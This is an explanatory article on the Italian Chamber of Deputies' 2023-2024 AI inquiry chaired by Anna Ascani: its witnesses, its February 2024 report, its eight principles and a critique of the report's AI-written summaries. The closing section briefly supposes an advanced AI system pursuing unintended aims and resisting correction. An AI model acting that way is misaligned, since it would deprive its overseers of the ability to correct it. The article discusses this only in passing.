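# Anna Ascani and the Italian Chamber of Deputies' inquiry on artificial intelligence

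## The committee, its chair and how the inquiry was run

Anna Ascani is an Italian politician of the Democratic Party, the largest party of the centre-left opposition. Since October 2022 she has been a Vice-President of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament. Between April 2023 and January 2024 she chaired an inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) by the Chamber's Supervisory Committee on Documentation Activities. The committee's members wanted to learn how AI could support parliament's work and how it might affect citizens' freedoms and democracy. They published the results in February 2024 as *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work*. In her introduction, Ascani describes it as one of the first reports of its kind in the world.

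### A committee for documents

A Vice-President's most visible duty is to preside over sittings in the President's place. The official record, the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2023), shows Ascani doing so on 23 March 2023, less than four weeks before the inquiry's first hearing. Vice-Presidents also sit on the Bureau (*Ufficio di Presidenza*), the Chamber's governing body. A Vice-President can chair the Supervisory Committee because it is a permanent body within the Bureau and acts on its behalf.

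Its business is parliamentary documentation: the research files, comparisons and summaries that the Chamber's offices prepare for committees and deputies. When a bill arrives, for instance, the research department reconstructs the chain of existing laws that the bill would alter and sets the text against European law and the decisions of the courts. The Supervisory Committee directs and checks this work. The Italian original of the report, the Camera dei deputati's *Utilizzare l'intelligenza artificiale a supporto del lavoro parlamentare* (2024), lists four tasks:

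1. The committee draws up general guidelines for the offices that produce documentation.
2. It makes proposals on documentation to the Chamber's other bodies and, when they ask, gives opinions on whether an initiative fits with existing work and has adequate means.
3. It sets the criteria under which public authorities, organisations and private individuals may consult the material, including on the Chamber's website.
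4. It approves the Chamber's publications plan.

These powers let the committee tell the Chamber's own offices how to use a piece of software, but it cannot pass a law on that software or impose anything on the company that makes it.

The committee had twelve members, six from the parties supporting Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government and six from the opposition. The government's supporters were Alessandro Amorese, Paolo Trancassini, Alessandro Manuel Benvenuto, Fabrizio Cecchetti, Ilaria Cavo and Rosaria Tassinari. The opposition members were Ascani, Stefano Vaccari, Filippo Scerra, Gilda Sportiello, Roberto Giachetti and Elisabetta Piccolotti.

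### Why documentation led to AI

The committee first held hearings on AI, with academics and people from the industry, in the previous parliament, which sat from 2018 to 2022. The Chamber's annual account of its administration, the *Relazione sullo stato dell'Amministrazione per il 2019*, explains why. Deputies increasingly wanted files that spanned several disciplines. Digitisation had made many more sources available, but somebody still had to select and organise them, and the committee hoped to find the areas of work where AI would help. After a hiring freeze of more than ten years, the Chamber's staff had also fallen from 1,738 to 1,042, and the administration was relying on technology to maintain its services.

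Those earlier hearings produced an overview of tools, most of them in use in private companies, but did not settle which ones the Chamber should try. Meanwhile, the Chamber's offices were testing a machine translation system built by the European institutions and working with an engineering department at Roma Tre University on software to read handwritten papers from the archives of the Kingdom of Italy. They also studied a program to put amendments in the order the Chamber's rules require. Speech recognition already produced the first draft of the verbatim record of debates.

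All of these tools convert or sort words that somebody has already written or spoken. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content on request, and it reached a mass public with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, five months before Ascani's committee opened its hearings. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. The model calculates which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Such a system can summarise a bill, compare two versions of it or draft a note on it in plain Italian. A documentation office does much the same work every day, so the committee had an obvious reason to return to the subject.

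It also had a reason for caution, because the model calculates what is likely, and a likely sentence can be false. When a model presents a false statement as fact, specialists call it a hallucination. In a parliamentary file this might be a statute that does not exist or a court ruling with the wrong outcome, and a deputy reading it an hour before a vote would have little chance of noticing. The Chamber of Deputies' report notes that a person already checked the output of the Chamber's older AI tools before release. Someone checking a transcript can replay the recording, but checking a fluent summary of several hundred pages is slower because it may mean going back to the pages.

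### The two aims and the law in the making

The inquiry's first aim, which followed directly from the committee's mandate, was to find uses for AI in support of parliamentary work. The second, which went well beyond the mandate, was to examine how far the technology had come and what ethical and legal problems it posed for individual freedoms and the stability of democracies. The report includes breaches of data protection and copyright, hallucinations and the manipulation of people among these problems. Its foreword connects the two aims by arguing that generative AI could change how parliament produces and consumes information and how elected representatives relate to the public, so parliament ought to lead the change on criteria that it has discussed openly, and not treat it as a burden imposed from outside.

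While the committee was at work, the European Union was still settling its own law, the AI Act, a regulation that sets duties according to risk. It bans a small number of uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, providers must show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most obligations do not apply to systems with little risk.

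The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a briefing by the Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati for Italian delegates to a conference in Brussels, gives the timetable since then. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, the day before the inquiry's fourth hearing, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, exactly a month before the last hearing. Most witnesses who spoke about the Act were therefore speaking about a draft. This matters especially for the companies, because the December deal contained separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic build. It exempted free, open-source models from most of these duties unless the models posed systemic risks. All but one of the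 hearings took place before those terms existed. Final adoption followed in the spring of 2024, after the inquiry had closed.

### How it differed from the Chamber's other inquiries

The Italian text calls the committee's work an *indagine conoscitiva*, or fact-finding inquiry. The term also refers to a formal procedure under Rule 144 of the Chamber's rules, which standing committees use to gather evidence in their own policy fields. Two standing committees opened such inquiries into AI while Ascani's was under way, and the inquiries are easy to confuse.

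The committee on industry, commerce and tourism voted unanimously on 3 August 2023 to examine AI in Italian production. It heard 82 organisations and individual experts over 17 sittings and approved its conclusions on 24 April 2024 (Camera dei deputati, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). The Labour Committee decided on 28 September 2023 to hold its own inquiry. It heard the labour minister first, took evidence until June 2024 and approved a final document in March 2025 (Camera dei deputati, *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra Intelligenza Artificiale e mondo del lavoro*, 2025).

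The industry committee meant to review the existing rules and propose new ones, and the Labour Committee wanted to prompt laws that would raise productivity and protect workers. Standing committees examine bills, so they can use evidence directly in lawmaking. Ascani's committee has no such role, but it could use its evidence to guide the Chamber's offices, make proposals to the Bureau and publish what it had learned. A member who wanted a law had to table a bill like any other deputy, as Ascani did with a proposal on labelling AI-generated content.

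### Eight hearings and a journey to the United States

The committee held its hearings at the Chamber, with some witnesses joining remotely. Each witness gave a presentation and then had a discussion with the members, which often went beyond the presentation's subject. The report gives the following calendar.

| Date | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 18 April 2023 | Paolo Benanti, Pontifical Gregorian University; Rita Cucchiara, University of Modena and Reggio Emilia |
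| 3 May 2023 | Maurizio Ferraris, University of Turin; Gianluca Misuraca, polytechnic universities of Madrid and Milan |
| 6 June 2023 | Pier Luigi Dal Pino and Mattia De Rosa, Microsoft |
| 15 June 2023 | Alessio Del Bue, Italian Institute of Technology; Nestor Maslej, Stanford University |
| 28 June 2023 | Anna Makanju, OpenAI |
| 5 July 2023 | Gianfranco Basti, Pontifical Lateran University |
| 11 July 2023 | Naila Murray and Angelo Mazzetti, Meta |
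| 9 January 2024 | Michael Sellitto and Orowa Sikder, Anthropic |

Seven of the fourteen witnesses came from research and seven from companies. Among the researchers, Benanti teaches moral theology, while Ferraris and Basti are philosophers. Cucchiara and Del Bue work on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Misuraca spoke mainly about AI in government, and Maslej manages the AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of trends in the field. Four of the company witnesses (Dal Pino, Makanju, Mazzetti and Sellitto) worked in public policy or government affairs, and the other three (De Rosa, Murray and Sikder) held technical posts.

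The briefing by the Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati, dated 25 January 2024, adds a fifteenth name to this calendar, listing Boris Power, then head of partnerships research at OpenAI, next to Makanju. It also counts twelve sittings, while the report gives dates for only eight hearings. The other four sittings were presumably meetings without witnesses.

The committee held seven of its eight hearings within twelve weeks in the spring and early summer of 2023. A delegation visited Seattle and San Francisco from 22 to 26 October 2023, midway through the six-month gap before the last hearing. It met senior executives of Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and researchers from Stanford. They discussed AI's potential, its ethical and legal problems, its consequences for democracies and its possible uses in parliament. The Chamber of Deputies' report concludes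 from the trip that Europe and Italy needed timely and "technology-neutral" regulation, meaning rules that govern what people do with AI and do not depend on one technical design.

On the trip, the delegation met Amazon, Salesforce and Google, none of which had appeared in Rome. The committee still heard from much the same kinds of people, since the delegation again met technology companies and academics. Anthropic, which is also based in San Francisco, is not on the list of meetings and gave evidence at the January hearing.

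Ascani's introduction describes an open and inclusive method involving experts, academics and business. The report lists no witness from a trade union, a news organisation or a civil society group. The standing committees heard a wider range of witnesses. On one day in February 2024 the industry committee heard four union confederations and the data protection authority, and consumer associations also gave evidence to its inquiry, according to the Camera dei deputati. The Labour Committee heard the same four confederations and the professional order of journalists. Benanti, Microsoft and Meta gave evidence to all three inquiries.

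The narrow witness list is easy to defend for the first of the committee's aims. People who build or study language models are the right ones to ask whether a model can summarise a bill, and with only eight hearing days the committee had to choose. The list is harder to defend for the second aim. Journalists and unions could have described effects on rights and public debate that suppliers and professors do not see at first hand, since newspapers compete with machine-written text and have their articles copied to train the models, and employees have to work under automated systems. On those subjects the members had to rely on Benanti, Ferraris and the other scholars, and on companies with products to sell.

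## What researchers and companies told the committee

The witnesses who addressed the inquiry's first aim thought AI could help a parliament find, compare and summarise documents. They differed mainly over how far to trust the results.

Mattia De Rosa of Microsoft described a service on the website of Portugal's justice ministry, where citizens can ask about family law in everyday language. It answers from the ministry's collection of legislation and lists its sources. According to the Chamber of Deputies' summary of his evidence, De Rosa argued that developers can stop a model from inventing facts by giving it many documents and making it reason only from them. Anna Makanju of OpenAI made a weaker claim about a similar design. She suggested that parliament use a model as an assistant to a database of its own laws, for instance to check whether an earlier parliament had already passed something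 similar, and said that this would mitigate hallucinations. OpenAI had built a tool for the US Congress that summarises bills hundreds of pages long, but officials still reviewed each summary. Rita Cucchiara, in an essay for the report, attributed hallucinations to the way the systems learn and expected new designs to fix the problem only partly. Makanju's and Cucchiara's more cautious views are safer to rely on, since a model can still misread the documents it is given.

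Alessio Del Bue of the Italian Institute of Technology saw a more basic obstacle in parliament's records, which include text, images and video but often don't link a deputy's speech to the pictures of the same sitting. Somebody would have to structure this material before a model could use it, and parliament would need computing infrastructure and experienced technical staff.

The inquiry's wider aim divided the witnesses more sharply, starting with what AI would do to people's jobs.

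### Work

Paolo Benanti expected AI to replace skilled desk workers before many manual ones because they would be cheaper to replace. An employer can replace someone who works with numbers by buying computation, but replacing a food courier takes a robot, which costs more. Benanti also thought that in Italy, where the working population is shrinking, a "copilot", an AI assistant that works alongside an employee, could make up for some of the lost output.

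The companies were more reassuring. Makanju argued that technology eliminates tasks rather than jobs, so occupations change and new professions emerge. In her congressional example, the software produces a summary, and officials do the checking and final drafting. Naila Murray of Meta conceded more, saying she expected some existing jobs to become less common and others to appear that nobody could yet name, as had happened with earlier technologies. Orowa Sikder of Anthropic said technology should simplify people's work without shutting whole professions out of it.

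Makanju's distinction is less reassuring than it seems. If software takes over a third of the tasks of thirty officials, their office may keep all thirty and produce more, or keep only twenty. The outcome depends on whether anyone wants the extra work, which a count of tasks doesn't measure.

The philosopher Maurizio Ferraris regarded the replacement of labour as an old problem and asked who would share in the new wealth. He argued that this wealth comes from data, which everyone produces and a few companies exploit. He proposed "webfare", a system for sharing the returns with everyone. He also said people should be able to move their data from one service to another and use it for their own benefit. In the Chamber's summary, the proposal did not specify a collecting body or a way to price one person's data. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at Pisa, later gave the Chamber's Labour Committee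 a more concrete version, in which cooperatives would negotiate with the platforms and distribute the profits. He also suggested considering a universal basic income for people who could not find adequate work.

The Labour Committee's findings, approved on 19 March 2025 and published by the Camera dei deputati, support Benanti's view of who is exposed. AI can automate complex intellectual work, whereas earlier machines mostly took over physical and repetitive work. The committee also expected, like Murray, that some sectors would lose jobs and others would gain them, but added that the new jobs may come later than the losses and go to different workers. Assocontact, which represents call centres, had told the committee that generative AI might make at least 30% of their workforce redundant. Officials from the European Commission's research centre cited an Italian estimate that 220,000 public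 employees could be replaced.

The committee put training first and proposed considering special income support for workers whom the new labour market leaves behind. It also warned against alarmist forecasts. One weakness in its advice is that data analysis and programming, two of the fields where it expected new opportunities, are intellectual work of the kind it thought AI could automate. In June 2023, nearly two years earlier, Del Bue had told Ascani's committee about copilots that write software.

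More recent evidence also favours Benanti, with one exception. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of the survey that Nestor Maslej presented to the inquiry, finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. But self-driving vehicles have reached mass deployment, so people who drive for a living may be less secure than his courier example suggests. MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* adds that workforce disruption has "moved from prediction to reality", with young workers affected first. This casts some doubt on the view that only tasks disappear. Beginners often do the simpler tasks, and an employer who gives these to software can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone.

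### Rules

No witness opposed regulation, and Microsoft asked for a good deal of it. Pier Luigi Dal Pino presented a plan that the company's president, Brad Smith, had set out in Washington on 25 May 2023. It had five points:

1. Governments, and not technology companies, should lead the work on safety standards, which should be global.
2. Lawmakers should require "safety brakes" for cases in which an algorithm creates risks that people had not conceived of.
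3. The law should distinguish between the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users.
4. Companies should be transparent, and non-profit academic institutions should have access to the technology.
5. Public and private bodies should cooperate on problems such as sustainability and the defence of democracy.

Dal Pino said that self-regulation would not be enough for the safety brakes. The difficulty is deciding when to apply them. Engineers can program a system to stop when it crosses a known limit, but they cannot list in advance the signs of a danger nobody has imagined. In such cases, the brake is probably a person with the authority and means to switch the system off.

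Makanju of OpenAI welcomed regulation by democratic governments and thought the draft AI Act was going in the right direction, but wanted more detail on questions such as transparency when people interact with AI. Angelo Mazzetti of Meta asked for a balance between reducing risks and leaving room for the technology to develop. The Act's history partly supports him, since negotiators had to add the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

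The philosopher Gianfranco Basti wanted to build some of the rules into the machine. He distinguished between external control by a human operator and control through algorithms based on deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. He considered external control weak because machines react to changes faster than the human brain can, and because deep-learning systems reach decisions in ways that even their programmers cannot see.

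Basti's example was online trading. An ordinary trading program looks for the trade *x* that brings the highest profit, P(*x*). Basti would add prohibitions, for instance on using capital from the mafia or from the exploitation of workers. The program would then look for the highest P(*x*) only among the trades that break none of them, so it would reject a prohibited trade however profitable it was. An automated audit would check that the system complied.

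The idea suits trading because software can check each transaction before it goes through. Even there, the program needs information about where the money came from, which money launderers try to hide. A rule that a language model must respect human dignity would be much harder to write in this form, because people disagree about which sentences violate it.

Basti also thought that the AI Act treats AI systems as objects, whereas autonomous systems act as "artificial moral agents" and share responsibility with people. The Labour Committee later concluded instead that people who use AI remain answerable for what they do with it, even when an algorithm has partly determined the result. That rule is more practical for a parliament, because voters can hold a deputy to account but not a program.

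Gianluca Misuraca considered the state as a user of AI as well as its regulator. He divided the task into governing AI, through rules and barriers; governing *with* AI, by giving officials tools while people keep control of decisions; and governing *through* AI, by exploiting its "superhuman" potential. The third is in tension with keeping people in control. If officials rely on a system because it detects more than they do, they will find it hard to know when to overrule it. Ferraris was stricter, insisting that nobody can delegate political decisions to machines.

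The AI Act's bans began to apply in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August. People with less at stake than Meta have since supported Mazzetti's call for flexibility. The Labour Committee warned against over-regulation and pointed out that small firms would struggle to find the experts they need to comply with the Act, which could leave their employees less protected than those of large companies. The *Rapporto del Comitato sull’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), from Italy's communications authority, AGCOM, has a section in its first chapter on the Act's "crisis phase".

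Transparency has declined. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about several of their largest systems, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the amount of training data. Makanju had assured the committee that OpenAI was committed to transparency, but she was referring to published evaluations, which cover a model's performance but not how the company made it. The record since then strengthens the case for requiring disclosure by law.

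### Information and democracy

Benanti worried most about the kind of knowledge AI produces. People once explained rain by its purpose, saying that it rains because the fields need water. Modern science explains it by a cause, the instability of the atmosphere. An AI system works from correlation, much as someone might infer rain from seeing open umbrellas. Correlation is often good enough for a prediction, but opening an umbrella does not cause rain. Benanti therefore wanted legal and ethical safeguards to ensure that someone checks what the systems produce.

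A system that can predict what people will do can also steer them by the way it presents information, a practice called nudging. In an essay for the report, Benanti traced this to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. When the feedback loop is applied to people, a system records what they do, changes what it shows them and records their response. He feared that an information society built on such loops could become a "control society". People would still make choices, but they would lose what political philosophers call positive freedom, the ability to set their own goals without someone else's will determining them.

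In her essay, Cucchiara proposed systems for parliament itself that would check whether enough deputies are present, read lips to improve transcription and recognise staff by face or voice. Aware of the "Orwellian" associations, she argued that modern systems can learn from synthetic data and protect privacy by default. A camera could record only the speaker and blur everyone nearby, so that nobody could misinterpret a colleague who closed their eyes or looked at a phone. These safeguards address the fear of leaks and misuse better than they address Benanti's concern, since he objected to the loop of measurement and control even when it works as intended.

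Maslej brought the discussion back to harms that people could already see, warning of bias and of deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people. When someone asked the image generator Midjourney for influential people, it produced four pictures of elderly white men. Makanju told the committee that ChatGPT answers political and religious questions by stating that it has no opinions on those subjects. This is only a partial safeguard, because a system can show bias without being asked for an opinion, as Midjourney did.

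Mazzetti offered Meta's existing practice as a model for dealing with false information. A network of independent fact-checkers reviewed posts, and Meta reduced the visibility of those they found false or misleading. Eighteen months later, on 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending the programme in the United States and introducing community notes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content, recounts this in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*.

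Under the new system, users write notes on posts that they think need context, and other users rate the notes. An algorithm identifies notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, and Meta publishes a note once it passes a threshold. This appeals because no central authority decides what is true, but agreement takes time and few notes are published. The Board did not assess how well the programme works in the United States, but these features gave it "serious doubts" about whether notes can deal with misinformation linked to harm. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* reports that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a corrective note, though users may be correcting other posts.

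Meta still uses its older fact-checking system in Europe. XYZ's *Meta’s fact-checking U-turn* found that the company was working with fact-checkers in more than 100 countries, including European ones, and the Oversight Board cites press reports that Meta renewed contracts for 2026 with less money. The practice that Mazzetti recommended to Italian deputies therefore continues, but Meta can decide whether to keep it.

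Michael Sellitto of Anthropic recommended watermarking, in which a generator hides a pattern in the images, sound or text it produces so that software can later recognise them. Watermarking would help most with content from companies that cooperate. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark would not prove that content was made without AI.

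Sellitto also described an attempt to give the public a say in how a model behaves. Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. It asked a representative sample of Americans which principles they would want, and used the answers to train a new model. This is more democratic than having only its staff choose the principles, but Italians had no part in the poll, and the company decided what to do with the answers.

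The most serious warning about the news came outside the inquiry. In January 2024 Benanti, by then chair of the government's committee on AI in information and publishing, told another parliamentary committee that newsrooms without journalists could exist, Agenzia Vista reported. The following month, the professional order of journalists raised the danger with the Labour Committee. It feared that publishers would use generative AI to cut labour costs at the expense of content and so weaken public trust, but it accepted that the technology could be useful for taking over repetitive work and analysing large amounts of data.

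### Who holds the power

Maslej showed the committee how far control had moved from universities to companies. Until 2014, academic institutions released most of the leading machine-learning systems. In 2022 industry produced 32 major models and academia 3, because the systems had become larger and more expensive to train. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 is 87 from industry, 1 from academia and 7 from collaborations and other organisations. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI selected the models counted, so the figures are not a complete census, but the gap is far too wide for that to change the conclusion.

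Sellitto accepted that rising costs had pushed academics aside. He wanted governments to invest ambitiously in their ability to monitor and evaluate AI, so that private companies would not hold all the expertise. The request was sensible, and it also suited Anthropic, since it would have the state inspect models while leaving industry to build them.

Inspectors also need access to the models. Developers released 45 of 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's data for 2025 only through an interface that lets outsiders send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the company's computers. An evaluator can learn a lot from those answers but cannot examine the model itself without the company's help.

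Murray's solution was to release the models, as Meta had already done with OPT-175B and Llama. She argued that a larger community of researchers could then find their risks and potential, which would also increase public trust. Her argument is strongest where a company has something to hide, because researchers with their own copy can test it without permission. But developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it fully open for only 4, so researchers can often study what an open model does but not reproduce its training. A company also cannot recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

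For European governments, it also matters where the concentration is. Misuraca called for "digital sovereignty", meaning enough European autonomy in developing and governing AI to keep American and Chinese systems from decisively shaping European politics. Dal Pino urged Europe to be more than a regulator. He said it already had the skills to develop applications and should encourage innovative companies and start-ups.

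Both men wanted Europe to build AI, but they had different things in mind. A start-up that develops an application on an American model creates European jobs and perhaps a good product, but the model's owner still controls the price, access and rules. Microsoft, as a supplier, has good reason to welcome that arrangement. Misuraca's kind of autonomy would require Europe to have its own models and computing power, at far greater expense. Cucchiara cited BLOOM, an open multilingual model that more than 1,000 researchers developed with French support. She wrote that its results were interesting but not comparable with those of the large technology companies, which had invested much more.

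The gap has not closed. Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and 2 to Europe. The United States also has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. But even American companies depend on a foreign supplier, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips. Complete independence is therefore unrealistic for Europe, and Misuraca's aim makes more sense as a limit on how much any one foreign supplier can dictate.

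Cucchiara suggested that a public institution could set such a limit by buying an established product and adapting it, provided that it kept ownership of its data and could verify the results, or by experimenting with Italian research centres and start-ups. She warned that an institution relying only on foreign tools would be unable to trace information or reuse national data unless it first obtained explicit agreements from the suppliers.

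## The report of February 2024 and how it was received

The committee offered its findings as a "tentative conclusion", since the technology was still changing. The findings consist of four general reflections on AI, a three-stage plan for introducing it at the Chamber, and eight principles for its use. The report also contains summaries of the hearings, three experts' essays and a survey of AI in parliaments.

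### Four reflections

The committee began by distinguishing conventional programs, which respond to inputs as a programmer decided in advance, from newer systems, which adapt to situations that nobody specified. It added that this is why people call such AI "generative". That explanation is mistaken, because a spam filter also learns from examples but doesn't generate anything.

The second reflection concerns investment. Research and quality control are expensive, and public administrations need staff who understand how the systems work and what can go wrong. The committee thought new skills and tasks could offset job losses if there was enough training and planning. It also considered the environmental impact of data centres, which need space, electricity and constant cooling. It gave no figures, so this part would have been little help to the Bureau in drawing up a budget.

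On ethics, the committee put human dignity first. It feared that systems that can recognise faces, predict reactions and steer behaviour would reduce people to instruments. It also warned that a language model takes on the political, religious and moral leanings of the texts it learns from, and that expensive technology tends to deepen existing inequalities. AI systems use data about people who never benefit from these systems, and the committee compared this to taking those people's property, a comparison close to Maurizio Ferraris's view of data as wealth.

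In its last reflection, the committee argued that elected bodies must regulate AI. It contrasted the EU's AI Act with the American preference for self-regulation, but noted that President Biden had issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023.

The report's account of the AI Act was out of date when it was published. The committee described the 2021 proposal, although parliament's own offices had already briefed delegates on the December 2023 deal. The committee left out the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the law most relevant to any tool the Chamber might build on a system like ChatGPT. It also wrote that the data behind high-risk systems must be complete and free of errors, which the final law requires only as far as possible.

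The committee listed the combination of text and image generators with biometric data among the practices that Article 5 would ban, but even the 2021 draft of Article 5 contained no such ban. Gianluca Misuraca had told the committee that combining ChatGPT with biometric systems was a very serious risk, and someone seems to have turned his example into a rule.

### Three stages

The Chamber's Rule 79 requires standing committees to gather information while they examine a bill. The plan therefore starts with the offices that supply this information. AI would help these offices find and organise sources, especially on foreign law, and compare competing bills. It could also produce summaries and, where necessary, first drafts.

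Next, individual deputies would get tools for preparing bills, as well as the motions and questions they use to direct or scrutinise the government. In the final stage, members of the public could ask in everyday language what parliament or a particular deputy had done on a subject.

This order is sensible, although the committee did not explain it. At first, the model's output reaches readers only through experienced officials. By the end it reaches the public directly, and if the public tool overlooked a deputy's bill on housing, voters might conclude that the deputy had ignored the issue.

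The committee made each step depend on adequate testing and evaluation, but set no timetable and did not define success. It also left out a stage for structuring parliament's records, despite Alessio Del Bue's warning.

### Eight principles

The committee gave each principle only a few lines. The right-hand column below suggests measures that would put them into practice.

| Principle | What the committee asks for | What it could require in practice |
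|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Parliament can explain how its systems work, and readers can recognise AI products | Labels on AI-assisted files; contracts that give the Chamber technical documentation |
| Information integrity | Good training data and reliable output, without errors or hallucinations | Checks against the original documents; regular tests with known answers |
| Human accountability | People who choose or use a system answer for their decisions | A named official who approves each product |
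| Training, skills and awareness | Users have up-to-date legal and technical knowledge and understand AI's limits | Repeated courses for officials, deputies and their staff |
| Public participation | The widest possible contribution to decisions about AI in parliament | Consultation before the Chamber buys or builds a tool |
| Security and robustness | Systems protect parliament's data and work even in unforeseen conditions | Limits on where confidential drafts may go; a plan for outages |
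| Public benefit | AI serves the public, respects fundamental rights and fosters environmental sustainability | A stated purpose for each tool; a comparison with simpler and less energy-hungry ones |
| Preventing interference | Nobody uses AI to manipulate parliament or weaken its independence | Tests for political slant; checks whenever a supplier changes the model |

Transparency is the hardest to achieve in full because of the opacity that Gianfranco Basti described and because the leading developers are increasingly secretive. The Chamber can realistically record which documents a model received, which version of the model was used and who edited the result. Those records would show how a file was produced, but not why the model generated a particular sentence.

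The committee described the principles as proposals open to discussion. The principles do not name any use of AI that parliament should rule out, or any body to check compliance. The committee nevertheless wrote that respecting them, together with the law, "guarantees" the reliability of parliamentary work, although no set of principles can guarantee that.

### AI already in parliaments

The Chamber first used AI in the 1990s, to classify deputies' questions, motions and similar documents by subject. Officials confirmed each classification until the process became fully automatic. Since 2020 software has also produced live subtitles for the Chamber's web television. These examples are hard to reconcile with the foreword's statement that a person still checks the output of the Chamber's AI systems before release. Letting the software work alone is reasonable here, because a wrong label or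 subtitle usually does little harm. But the committee's principle that human control must "always" be guaranteed makes no exception for such cases.

Ernesto Belisario, a lawyer who specialises in AI, surveyed other parliaments for the report. The US House of Representatives has a tool that shows how a bill would change existing law. It reads the references in the bill, retrieves the provisions they point to and works out the amendments. Belisario gives its accuracy as 90%. If that means it gets one amendment in ten wrong, it would make about five mistakes on a bill that changes fifty provisions, so a lawyer still has to read the result.

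Members of the public can vote and comment on bills in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, and a single bill can attract 30,000 comments, far more than any deputy could read. A system called Ulysses analyses them all and picks out what people like and dislike about the bill. This gives deputies a usable overview, but the people who choose to comment are not a representative sample of Brazilians.

Belisario reported that only 10% of the world's parliaments had adopted AI by 2020, a figure from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments. The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) now puts the share that report using AI at 88%, according to preliminary data. Rey (2026) writes in *Governance, Data, Technology* that the full survey covers 118 parliamentary chambers in 89 countries. A chamber with one transcription program could presumably answer yes,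 so the 88% figure measures how widely AI has spread but not how much parliaments rely on it.

Unofficial use of generative AI complicates a plan in stages, because a deputy with a private chatbot account can reach the second stage before the Chamber has finished the first. Belisario found that where parliamentarians used generative AI to draft legislation, they had mostly done so on their own initiative. By May 2026, officials from 23 parliaments were similarly telling the IPU that staff and members often use their own tools without declaring it. Several parliaments had found that offering a supported alternative worked better than trying to ban these tools. The legal scholar Giuseppe Verrigno (2026), in *Quando il Parlamento incontra la "tecnica"*, warns that unofficial use could create new obstacles to parliamentary business, particularly when deputies write amendments.

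### The summary that AI models wrote

The report also contains a small trial of generative AI. After the summaries of the hearings, it lists 17 points on which the experts agreed and 15 on which they differed. AI models wrote both lists, as the report states. With help from the company Sciamlab, a system called Amaca GVS condensed the witness summaries into main points and then looked for points of agreement and disagreement. The English footnote suggests that an algorithm also wrote the witness summaries, but according to the Italian original, the system only received them. The system used one model from Meta and three from OpenAI, and the material it processed included evidence from both companies.

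Most items in the lists have a basis in the testimony, but the testimony often does not show that the experts agreed on them. "Data security" is the clearest example. Anna Makanju had assured the committee that OpenAI never used customers' data for operational training and kept it only briefly, to prevent misuse. The list repeats this almost word for word as a point of agreement, without naming OpenAI. No other witness summary mentions how long a supplier keeps customers' data.

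The same thing happened to Basti's position, "machine ethics", and to Misuraca's, "digital sovereignty". The advice to keep investing because larger models perform better came from Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, which builds such models.

Some of the disagreements are just as doubtful. One entry contrasts experts who think larger models perform better with others who say rising costs have pushed academics aside. Sellitto had made both points, one after the other, and they are compatible. Another contrasts AI's harm to the environment with its benefits, both of which Nestor Maslej had mentioned. Six headings, including those on jobs, bias and responsibility, appear in both lists.

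Mattia De Rosa was more confident than Makanju that developers could prevent hallucinations. This difference mattered to the committee, but the models omitted it. The list instead pairs De Rosa's argument for large document collections with OpenAI's unrelated promise to delete customer data.

The method probably explains much of this. Each round of summarising shortens the text and can easily drop names. Once "OpenAI ensures" becomes "there is a strong emphasis", a model can no longer determine whether one witness or all fourteen held the view. The models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better, but they would have the same problem if the names were missing.

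Looking for hallucinations is not enough to protect information integrity. A checker who asked only whether someone had said these things would have passed most of the list. The checker also has to ask who said them and whether anyone else agreed.

The report did less well on human accountability. The footnote names the software, the models and the company, but not anyone who checked the lists against the evidence. Pairs of asterisks, which language models commonly use to mark bold type, remain around every heading in both the Italian and English versions, so the editing was probably light. The witness summaries fill about twenty pages, and an official could have found the main faults in an afternoon. The committee did follow its principle of transparency by labelling the lists and publishing them with the evidence, so readers can check them.

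### Loss of control

One of the AI-written disagreements, headed "Control of AI", mentions systems to reduce unforeseen risks. Apart from this and Microsoft's proposal for "safety brakes", the report has almost nothing on how people could lose control of advanced AI, for instance because a system pursues aims its developers did not intend and resists correction. The ethical reflection is about surveillance, manipulation and bias. Under the principle of human accountability, the people who choose and use a system have duties, on the assumption that it will do as they tell it.

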